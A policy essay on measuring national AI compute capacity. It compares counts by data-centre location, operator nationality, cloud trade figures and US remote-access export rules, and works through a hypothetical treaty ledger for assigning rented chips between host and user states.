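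### Why a state would want a count

Governments can enforce their rules most easily on equipment in their own territory. A government that hosts AI chips could, for example, require developers to have a model audited before training it there. To know whether it has that option, it needs a host tally, which counts chips by location. A government that worries about what its own or a rival's companies can build needs a user tally, which counts chips by who uses them.

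An international agreement on AI could require states to report their computing capacity or keep it below a limit. No such agreement exists, but the United States already limits sales of some AI chips to China. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, a company that wants a licence to sell certain AI chips to China must certify that total shipments of each chip to China and Macau do not exceed 50 percent of shipments to US customers. This quota counts chips by destination, so a chip that a Chinese firm rents in Malaysia does not count towards it.

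### Counting cloud regions

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) was the first attempt to map the world's AI compute. It covered the cloud regions of six large providers, three from the United States (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three from China (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). A cloud region is a cluster of linked data centres in one area. Customers choose the region where their work will run, so providers have to show which chips each region offers. In October 2023, the researchers used the providers' websites and customer menus to record where customers could rent five kinds of Nvidia GPU.

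They found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately from mainland China. GPUs were available in 101 of those regions, in 30 countries.

| Country | Regions with GPUs | With A100 | With H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| United States | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| Singapore | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Japan | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 | 0 |

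China has the most regions with GPUs, but the United States comes first if only the stronger chips count. Seventeen countries had A100s or H100s, which were best suited to training new models. Another 13 had only V100s, which can run finished models but are slow for training. The remaining countries had no GPUs from these providers.

The census counts a region with a few dozen H100s the same as one with 20,000, so it doesn't measure capacity. None of the ten experts the researchers interviewed, including three from the cloud companies, would or could give chip counts. But they generally agreed that American regions were likely to have more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, so the true American lead is probably larger than the table shows.

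Private clusters are missing as well. Meta was investing in some 340,000 H100s and A100s at about that time, according to the same paper, and none of them would appear in a list of what the public can rent. Google's TPUs are also absent, although the researchers thought TPUs made up a significant fraction of all AI compute. The figures are three years old, which is longer than a generation of chips lasts.

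The count doesn't show where users live, which is its most serious omission for comparing compute by host country with compute by user country. The interviews suggest that users often live outside the host country. A developer in Brazil can usually send a training job to an American cloud region with little loss of speed, so part of the capacity in the American row serves foreigners. A voice assistant needs chips closer to its users, because distance delays its answers. Host and user tallies will therefore probably differ more for training than for running finished models.

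### The OECD's version

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, developed the census into a method for regular use in its 2025 working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*. The method covers nine providers that together receive over 70 percent of the world's spending on public cloud services. *The geography of AI compute*, the OECD's summary of the paper, describes the 2023 census as a pilot and reports 101 regions in OECD member countries, with or without GPUs. This is a different count from the 101 regions that had GPUs, and the match is a coincidence.

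The OECD has since automated the count. Its software queries the providers' public interfaces and records availability zones, the smaller units that make up a region. The updated data cover seven providers, including Baidu and the European firm Exoscale, but not yet Huawei, Oracle or CoreWeave. They also cover Google's TPUs and Amazon's own AI chips, which the 2023 census left out.

Each zone goes into one of four tiers according to its best chip, or into a fifth category if it has no GPU. A zone in the top tier can train models, one in the second can adapt existing models, and one in the third can only run them. The A100 and the H100 share the top tier, although the H100 has about three times the TPP of the A100. A single A100 also puts a zone in the top tier, even if the zone's other chips are thousands of weaker ones.

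The OECD acknowledges that its data show whether a chip is available but not how many there are, and it hopes to add estimates of energy use and data centre capacity. The data still record only the country that hosts the compute, not the customer's country. The OECD could not easily add the customer's country, because the public interfaces show what a provider offers but not who rents it.

### Who runs the data centres

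A third way to count is by the nationality of the company in charge. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) gathered public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States that were announced or built by the third quarter of 2024. They searched 193 countries and found projects in 123. They recorded each project's operator, defined as the company that runs the site or provides its cloud services. An operator doesn't necessarily own the chips. Equinix, which is on their list, mainly rents space to firms that bring their own servers.

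Few of the projects have public chip counts, so the researchers used investment as a proxy for capacity. Investment totaled $360 billion, including projects not yet built.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic company (outside the US and China) | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | about 0% |
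| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

(The shares don't add up to exactly 100 percent because of rounding and overlaps.)

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for almost half of the investment, because their projects are much larger. Among projects that mention AI, American companies' share of the investment is 56 percent.

The projects with no identified operator, in the last row of the table, make these figures uncertain. The American share would stay at 48 percent if American companies ran none of those projects, and would rise to 84 percent if they ran all of them. The sample also almost certainly misses many data centres in China, which publishes little about them.

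Still, the result differs greatly from a count by location. Richardson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American firms run all of that and 48 percent of the rest, they run about three quarters of the total. This figure mixes capacity with dollars and is probably too high because of the missing Chinese sites, but only a very large error would bring it down to 54 percent.

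States commonly claim authority over what happens in their territory and what their companies do abroad, so a data centre in Frankfurt run by Microsoft has to obey both German and American law. The state where the customers live may also claim authority. Richardson and colleagues use these overlapping claims to argue that a country doesn't gain full control over its AI compute just by hosting the data centres. The overlap also means that three governments could each have a defensible reason to count the same chips in their own total.

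### What trade figures say about users

Trade statistics come closest to a count by user, because they record sales from one country to another. The World Bank estimates that the United States supplies 87 percent of the world's exports of cloud computing and data storage. In 2021 China and Germany supplied 6 percent each, and all other countries together supplied 1 percent.

Set beside the other measures, this gives a third picture.

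| Basis | Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Cloud regions with GPUs, 2023 | 22 | 27 |
| Location | Co-location capacity, 2025 | nearly 40% | 7% |
| Operator | Investment in projects outside the US, to 2024 | 48% | 5% |
| Sales abroad | Cloud exports, 2021 | 87% | 6% |

The rankings of smaller countries change too. Germany had fewer GPU regions than Singapore in 2023, but it ties with China for second place among exporters. Ireland had as many regions with A100s as the United Kingdom and hosts American companies' data centres that serve much of Europe, yet it is grouped with the countries that make up the last 1 percent of exports. This is probably because the World Bank compiled these shares from companies' annual reports, which would count Amazon's sales from Dublin as American.

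High-income countries bought about 84 percent of American cloud exports in 2023, upper-middle-income countries 14 percent and lower-middle-income countries 2 percent. France, Germany and the United Kingdom together bought about as much as all developing countries. Tallying compute by the user's country would presumably move these three countries up, but nobody has compiled such a tally.

American exports of cloud computing and data storage came to 8.3 billion dollars in 2023, equal to only 4 percent of the revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three big American providers. Foreigners surely buy a larger share than that, but some of those sales aren't counted as exports. When a German carmaker rents chips in Frankfurt from an American company's German subsidiary, for example, no service crosses a border. The export figures also combine AI with storage and ordinary computing.

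China buys only 2 percent of American cloud exports, or about 170 million dollars' worth. This is a poor measure of how many American-designed chips Chinese firms use, because the firms can also rent chips in third countries. NPR reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) that Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling such access to Chinese companies. If the suspicion is correct, a count by user would credit those chips to China, but American cloud export statistics would not include the rentals.

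### Company accounts blur the picture further

Even within one company, revenue and profit are a poor guide to where the compute is. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) traced how data centres appear in American national accounts. They estimate that roughly half of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States, but say it is unclear how the location of data centres translates into the revenue and profit that the companies' American subsidiaries report.

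One cause is transfer pricing, the prices that parts of the same company charge each other. Suppose an Irish subsidiary earns 100 million dollars from customers in Germany and pays its American parent 80 million for software and the use of the brand, so 20 million stays in Ireland. If the company sets the fee at 30 million instead, 70 million stays in Ireland, three and a half times as much, even though the same chips did the same work for the same customers.

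Irish statistics show how much this can matter. *The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle* (2026), an exploratory study, found a moderate correlation (0.41) between Irish data centres' electricity use and GDP in recent years. The study attributes the link mainly to multinationals, whose activity is included in both figures, and recommends repeating the test with an Irish income measure designed to reduce such distortions.

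Prices also vary. Carpinelli and colleagues found that a year's rent for a rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs ranged from 6.6 to 10.1 million dollars at the big cloud providers, or 10 to 16 dollars per GPU-hour. Large customers negotiate their own terms, which are often secret. Two countries could therefore import the same number of GPU-hours, yet one could report a bill about 50 percent higher than the other's.

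The product categories are no more precise. American exports of computer services ran at an annual rate of 82 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2025, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. That is ten times the World Bank's figure for 2023, mostly because the category is much wider and includes cloud services as only one part. The big providers don't separate AI from their other cloud business in their accounts, and a company like Meta that uses its own chips sells no computing that a trade statistician could record.

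A national count of compute would therefore have to be based on physical records, such as chips installed and hours run. Governments have begun to ask for some of these records. Norway requires data centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues.

### What US export rules record about users

The United States has gone furthest in asking who uses the chips, although it does so to restrict access, not to compile statistics. For years it asked only where the chips went. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, decided that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese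 company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore still legally rent one in another country.

The January 2026 rule that set the 50 percent quota also introduced the first record of users. It lets companies apply to sell chips to China if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, as Nvidia's H200 does. The applicant must list remote users who are in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one. The buyer must also check its customers' identities to keep out users whom the United States has barred. But the list covers only chips that need this licence, and it doesn't include how much compute each user rents.

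A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said it wanted to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the current American government term for advanced AI.) Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The duty applies worldwide and continues if a data centre takes on such customers later.

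Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, puts the threshold at 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s, which have the same rating as H100s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. Data centres that were already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

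To comply with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with an American parent are exempt if the seller files reports. The American government should therefore learn a good deal about which chips arrive in those five countries and who owns them.

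These records are still far from a full user tally. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected data centres, 7,000 in all, without reaching the threshold at any of them. The rules don't cover chips that contain no controlled American technology. They also don't cover French, Indian and Japanese customers, since the United States does not want to keep chips from them, but a full tally would have to include these customers. Data centres that only run recommendation systems for shops and social media are also exempt from the remote access controls.

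The two rules also define a foreign user differently. An American company's office in Shanghai belongs on the January list because of its location, but it doesn't count towards the November threshold because its parent is American. Classifying the office by its parent is reasonable for security, since the parent controls it, but would cause errors in statistics.

China objected the day after the rule came out. Its foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, the use of one country's law to control what happens in another, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. China has a commercial interest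 in the outcome, but it has also identified something unusual about these records. The state collecting them is often neither the host of the chips nor the home of the users. A data centre in Malaysia would report on its Chinese customers to Washington, and no copy would have to go to Malaysia or China.

### No adjustment for compute so far

Nobody appears to have proposed an Article 6-style adjustment for compute, in which a host state and a user state would make matching entries for rented capacity. None of the counts described here includes one, and the American rules don't provide for one. A less prominent paper may propose one, but the idea hasn't entered the public debate over these rules.

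That isn't surprising, because no treaty yet sets national targets or limits for compute that double counting could undermine.

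## How an adjustment ledger for AI compute would work

If a treaty limited each state's compute, it would have to specify which state's total a rented chip counts toward. The ledger below is an attempt to answer that question by adapting the carbon rules, with two imaginary states as the test case.

State H hosts 100,000 AI chips. Firms in state U rent 40,000 of them, and H's own firms use the other 60,000. U also hosts 20,000 chips, which only its own firms use. Arrangements like this already exist. According to a South Korean news report, *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026), the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres.

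The two states have 120,000 chips between them, but their tallies may not add up to that.

| How the states count | H's tally | U's tally | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both by location | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| Both by use | 60,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| H by location, U by use | 100,000 | 60,000 | 160,000 |
| H by use, U by location | 60,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |

Governments could agree to count chips either by where they are or by who uses them. If both states use the same method, the sum of their counts is correct without any adjustment. Carbon is different because an emissions inventory can't show who paid for a cut, so a buyer's claim always needs an extra entry.

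A ledger is useful if countries want to count compute by use and trace that count to physical chips. Country H starts with the number of chips on its territory and subtracts 40,000, and country U adds 40,000 to its own count.

| | On its territory | Rented to foreigners | Rented abroad | Adjusted tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 100,000 | −40,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| U | 20,000 | 0 | +40,000 | 60,000 |
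| Total | 120,000 | −40,000 | +40,000 | 120,000 |

The result is the same as if both had counted by use, but each chip U adds now corresponds to one that H has declared and that an inspector could visit.

### What carries over from the carbon rules

Both tallies need a common physical baseline. For carbon this is the national inventory, and for compute it would be a register of chips by site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes rules for such a register in a draft treaty to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Each state would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, listing the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Broken and surplus chips would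 stay on it until the treaty's technical body had arranged for someone to certify their destruction.

The draft also supplies a unit, the H100-equivalent, which converts other chips by their total processing performance. Without a common unit, the entries could fail to match even if both governments were honest. Suppose the 40,000 rented chips are A100s, which are equal to about 12,600 H100-equivalents. If H subtracted 40,000 and U added 12,600, the total would be 27,400 too low. The rest of the example assumes that every chip is an H100.

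This baseline is firmer than the one for carbon credits because it rests on whether a rented chip exists, not on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

H subtracts the transferred compute from its tally and U adds it, as the Glasgow rules require for transfers measured in megawatts. This holds even if governments want a low number of chips, because the signs depend on what is transferred. A country that sells emission reductions from a wind farm has to add those tonnes back to its emissions balance, since it can no longer count the reductions as its own. With a data centre, the host transfers the compute that the tally counts, so it subtracts that amount.

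A compute ledger needs an entry for returning chips as well as transferring them, because leases end, whereas emission cuts are transferred permanently. Say U's firms rent the 40,000 chips from 1 March to 31 August. If U takes them off its tally on 31 August but H waits to add them back until the last invoice clears on 30 September, neither state counts them for a month. Both states should therefore use the same event to trigger their entries. The best candidate is the hour in which the customer gains or loses the ability to run work on the chips. The date a contract is signed is too early, because the data centre may not exist yet. Under this rule, chips that U's firms have reserved but left idle count as U's, and unsold chips stay with H.

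Unique identifiers carry over only in part. Chips have serial numbers, but a cloud customer usually rents a quantity of a certain model and doesn't care which machines do the work. The provider may move a job between racks overnight. It makes more sense to number each lease and record its site, chip model, quantity and dates. Anyone with access to the register could then check that the leases at a site don't add up to more chips than the site holds.

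Nuclear accounting offers a close precedent for the matching tables. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for agreements under which states account to the agency for their nuclear material, states must report inventory changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. If the sender and the receiver report different amounts, the accounts show a "shipper/receiver difference", and every later correction must identify the entry it corrects. Monthly reports would suit rented chips better than the yearly tables of Article 6. In November 2026, days before the United States tightened its rules, Chinese companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad because they feared new restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). A yearly table, due the following April, would have shown that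 rush far too late.

Under the carbon rules, a host normally can't change an authorization for tonnes it has already transferred. Leases change often, so the equivalent rule for compute should allow any change to future months but none to past ones, except to correct an error. Otherwise U could look at its total in December and move the chips its firms had used in March back to the host's total.

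### Under a limit, nobody wants the chips

The ledger's main weakness is that each state under a compute limit would want chips counted as another state's, whereas in the carbon market both countries want credit for the same cut.

Suppose a treaty limits each state to 60,000 chips.

| | H reports | U reports | Reported total | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both make their entries | 60,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
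| H skips its entry | 100,000 | 60,000 | 160,000 | 120,000 |
| U skips its entry | 60,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |

H has a strong incentive to make its entry, because subtracting 40,000 chips brings it down to its limit. U benefits from omitting its entry, because it then appears to have room for 40,000 more chips. If U installs them, the two states will have 160,000 chips against a combined limit of 120,000. The user's entry is therefore the one most likely to be missing, whereas in carbon accounting it is the host's.

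The error to look for depends on the purpose of the count. If governments reported their compute mainly to attract investors, H would be the one tempted to skip its entry, and the total would be too high.

If U left out its entry, the matching tables would show the gap, because H would report a lease that U didn't. But H would have little reason to pursue the matter, since its own entry would already have given it what it wanted. Under Article 6, governments only ask each other not to count mismatched tonnes. In a compute treaty, a request like that would leave 40,000 chips out of both countries' tallies for as long as the dispute lasted.

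### Should the host keep the chips until the user state accepts them?

One remedy is a default rule that H may not subtract a chip until U confirms it will add that chip. If U refuses or doesn't answer, H reports 100,000 and U reports 20,000. The split between the two is wrong, but the total is still 120,000.

The default also puts pressure on U through its own companies. Without U's acceptance, H is 40,000 chips over its limit, so it will probably refuse to lease chips to firms whose government hasn't accepted the chips. Those firms will then ask their government to accept. Until U accepts, H is the right state to hold responsible, because it can send inspectors to the data centre or have it switched off, and U can't.

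Nuclear accounting has a similar rule, but it only partly supports the default. Under the IAEA model, an exporting state stays responsible for nuclear material until the recipient takes over, or at the latest until the material arrives. Rented chips have no arrival to set such a limit, so if U never accepted them, H would stay responsible indefinitely. The compute rule would therefore be harsher on hosts than the nuclear rule is on exporters.

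The main objection is the burden on hosts. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. The new American rule may endanger projects there that depend on Chinese demand (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). A host default would also expose Malaysia to decisions by China, which could let its companies sign leases, wait until the chips were running and then withhold its acceptance. Malaysia would then have to break either the contracts or its limit. Requiring acceptance before a lease begins would prevent this but slow every deal.

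Another objection is that the default understates how much compute U can use. U's official tally would be 20,000 chips while its firms were running work on 60,000, which could badly mislead a rival that judged U's strength by the tally. The ledger should therefore have a separate line for chips that H has assigned to U but U hasn't accepted.

The opposite default would move the chips to U's tally unless U objected within, say, 30 days. That would protect hosts when the other government doesn't respond. But H could then get chips off its own tally by naming a customer in U that exists only on paper, and U would have a month to disprove a claim about a building it can't enter. If the tallies are subject to a limit, the host default is better, because its mistakes count chips toward the wrong country but never drop them from the total. For statistics with no limit attached, either default would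 work, and an automatic transfer would be less work.

### Users outside the agreement

A state that hasn't joined the treaty won't accept any chips or file any tables. Suppose that of the 40,000 chips H leases to foreigners, 30,000 go to firms in U and 10,000 go to firms in a non-member, N. If H subtracts all 40,000, it reports 60,000 and U reports 50,000, so the total leaves out 10,000 chips on H's territory.

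The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, solved the same problem. UNEP's *Article 3* defines a state's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, but since 1993 a state has not been allowed to subtract exports to non-members. If H followed that rule, it would subtract only 30,000 chips and report 70,000, and the total would again be 120,000. The host default already produces this result, because N never accepts anything. Either way, H has a reason to prefer customers from member states, and N has a reason to join.

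Chips located in N are harder to deal with. If U's firms rent 5,000 of them, U should add 5,000, although no host subtracts them. The members' tallies would then correctly add up to 125,000, which covers the chips on their territory and the ones their firms rent outside it. But only U would know about the lease, and a limit would give it good reason not to report it. A strict limit could also encourage companies to build their data centres in N.

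Scher and colleagues would avoid both problems by denying non-members all access to such chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI, and only Scher and colleagues' proposal restricted non-members' access to cloud computing. The proposal assumes that the United States and China lead the coalition together, and a ban would be hard to enforce if they didn't.

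### Subsidiaries, resellers and customers' customers

The ledger also needs a definition of "user". *The potential impact of fiscal rule changes on digital products trade* shows how much that definition matters in a related field.

That 2026 paper attributes digital services tax payments to countries in two ways. Ireland is the largest payer when payments are assigned to the country of the subsidiary that makes the sale, with $1.37 billion of $2.92 billion. The United States is the largest when they are assigned to the country of the parent's headquarters, with $3.34 billion of $4.02 billion. The totals probably differ because only the first method counts a local subsidiary's sales as domestic.

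Suppose the 40,000 chips go to a company with headquarters in U, which rents them through a subsidiary in H. If H goes by where the subsidiary is registered, it sees a domestic customer and subtracts nothing. If U goes by headquarters, it adds 40,000, and the sum is 160,000. If the two states swap methods, H subtracts 40,000, U adds nothing, and the sum is 80,000. Both states need to define the customer's location the same way. Under a limit, they should use the location of the ultimate parent company, because anyone can set up a subsidiary in a week. This would take a good deal of investigation into ownership, and the treaty would still need a rule for joint ventures.

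Resellers are easier in principle. Say a broker in state R leases the chips from H and rents them to a firm in U. As with carbon, H subtracts the chips, U adds them, and R makes no entry for the resale. In practice, the broker may not want to tell H who its customers are. The host default also helps with this, because H can't subtract the chips until somebody names the final user and that user's state accepts them.

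The ledger should assign rented chips to the company that decides what runs on them, and trace them no further. That company could switch the chips from answering questions to training a new model. A company in U may also use its rented chips to answer questions from people in fifty countries, and nobody could sensibly divide the chips among them.

A large user could also split its demand into many small leases, as the American threshold for single data centres allows. Under the IAEA model, a state must give notice of exports above a certain amount and must add together smaller shipments to the same state within three months. A compute treaty could likewise add up all the leases one parent company holds in any three months. The total would have to include leases in every host state, because a company that rents 5,000 chips in each of eight states has as many as one that rents 40,000 in H.

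### Shared chips and leases that last hours

Many customers share chips or rent them for less than a day. The natural unit for such use is the chip-hour. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, says that counting chip-hours doesn't seem to need much new research. Suppose U's firms use the 40,000 chips for twelve hours a day and H's firms use them for the other twelve.

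| (chip-hours per day) | H's firms | U's firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that only one state's firms use | 1,440,000 | 480,000 | 1,920,000 |
| The 40,000 shared chips | 480,000 | 480,000 | 960,000 |
| Total | 1,920,000 | 960,000 | 2,880,000 |

The total is exactly what 120,000 chips can supply in 24 hours, so the accounts balance.

But a total of chip-hours can hide a short burst of heavy use. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to do that much computation, but 40,000 H100s at the same efficiency would take seven hours. The seven-hour run would use 280,000 chip-hours, the same as 32 chips running all year, so it would add only 32 chips to U's entry if the entry were a yearly average. Averaging also distorts totals under single-year climate targets, but in a compute ledger it could conceal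 a training run that the treaty is meant to prevent.

Each state should therefore also report its peak, meaning the largest number of chips its firms could use at any one time. Adding the states' peaks together can count shared chips twice. In the example with shared chips, H's firms peak at 100,000 at night and U's at 60,000 during the day, which makes 160,000 although only 120,000 chips exist. So the ledger would need chip-hours to check the states' reports against each other, and peaks only to flag bursts.

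The ledger could leave out customers who rent fewer than 16 chips in total, because their use would still be counted in H's tally. Thousands of such customers might use up part of H's limit, but tracking every one of them would surely be a greater burden.

### Counting by location only

All these complications come from assigning chips to users. The simpler alternative is to count chips only by location and report foreign use as a memorandum item, a figure listed beside the total but not included in it. National emissions inventories already report fuel for international flights and shipping this way.

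| | Counted | Memo: rented to foreigners | Memo: rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 100,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| U | 20,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Total | 120,000 | | |

If U left its memorandum item blank, the total would still be 120,000. Nobody has to accept anything, a seven-hour lease requires no entries, and a dispute about who owns a broker doesn't affect the main figures. This approach is also closer to what experts on AI treaties have in mind. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of chip locations, while only two require compute providers to identify their customers.

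A limit on the chips each state hosts would hold down the world total just as well as a limit on the chips each state uses, but it wouldn't keep a balance between states. Suppose H and U may each host 60,000 chips, and H leases all of its chips to U's firms. Both states respect their limits, but U's firms have the use of all 120,000 chips, so the treaty has failed if it was meant to stop either side from getting far ahead.

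A limit based on location is also hard on states that host chips for others. With 100,000 chips on its territory, H would be well over a limit of 60,000, even though its own firms use only 60,000. The Montreal Protocol offers a solution that needs no adjustment to the tallies. The treaty text in *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia (2023)* (Attorney General's Chambers, 2023) allows a state to transfer part of its production limit to another for a set period, provided that their combined production stays within their combined limits. Both must notify the treaty's secretariat of the terms.

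If U transferred 40,000 of its limit to H, H could host 100,000 chips and U 20,000, which is how many each has now. This gives the same result as the paired ledger, because raising H's limit by 40,000 has the same effect as lowering its tally by 40,000. But the governments would negotiate one transfer a year instead of an entry for every lease. A firm in U could still rent more chips than U's transfer covered, so this works best where H and U trust each other or where precise shares don't matter much.

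### Which design for which purpose

| Purpose | Simplest design that works | What inspectors need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the total number of chips | Location only | That declared chips exist, and that nobody has hidden others |
| Show which states depend on foreign chips | Location with a memorandum item | The same, plus a sample of customer records |
| Limit what each state's firms can use | Paired ledger with a host default | The same, plus who the customers are, who owns them and when each lease starts and ends |
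| Ban certain training runs | No tally is enough | What the chips are actually doing |

A limit on total compute is the easiest to verify. Baker and colleagues conclude that inspectors can verify a cap on the compute an actor owns with only declarations of ownership and a search for undeclared clusters. They don't need to know what anyone uses the chips for. The same reasoning applies to a cap by location. A ban on training runs is the hardest to verify, since U's firms could break it with 40,000 chips that both states had declared correctly.

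Confidentiality gets harder to protect in the same order. Cloud companies already treat the number of chips in each region as highly confidential, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues, so even for a count by location, the host and the inspectors would have to keep the figures for single sites to themselves and publish only national totals. The memorandum item adds one figure for each pair of states, and if U has only one large AI company, that figure reveals roughly how much compute the company rents.

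The paired ledger needs the most sensitive data, a record of which company rented how many chips and when. A competitor could use it to guess when the company's next model was coming. H's regulator would have to see the records for its data centres, and U's regulator the records for its firms, but neither needs to show them to the other. Each could turn a lease record into a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely if anything in the record changes, and give only the code to the treaty's secretariat. If both regulators submit the same code, the secretariat can tell that the entries match without learning anything about the customer. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar check on whether a company's statements in one place match those it makes elsewhere.

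This has two drawbacks. First, an outsider could guess a simple record and test the guess against the code, so each lease would need a long random number known only to its parties and their regulators. Second, if H records 40,000 chips and U records 39,999, the codes look entirely different, so the secretariat can't tell a typing error from a missing lease. The regulators would have to open the records that don't match.

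A ledger cannot reveal chips that both states leave out. Suppose H hides 20,000 of the chips it leases to U's firms. It declares 80,000 chips, subtracts the 20,000 leased chips it did declare, and reports 60,000. U adds the same 20,000 and reports 40,000. The two tables match, but the combined total is 20,000 too low. H meets its limit and still collects the rent, and U has room for 20,000 more chips. A count by location would also miss the hidden chips.

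Hiding chips on that scale may be possible today. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them but identified the facilities for only 15 percent. Epoch covered only large sites and used public sources, so governments could certainly do better. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that hold about 10,000 H100s or more, but H could spread its 20,000 chips over forty ordinary-looking buildings.

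Other records could expose the gap. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was already mapping which Nvidia chips Chinese companies legally rent abroad, so a third state may know about leases that neither H nor U reports. Chip makers' records would be a better source. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, so a treaty body that could read its delivery records, and those of the firms that sell the chips on, would have a count that neither H nor U controls. If those records showed 120,000 chips going to the two states and the states declared only 100,000, inspectors would know to look for another 20,000, though not where.
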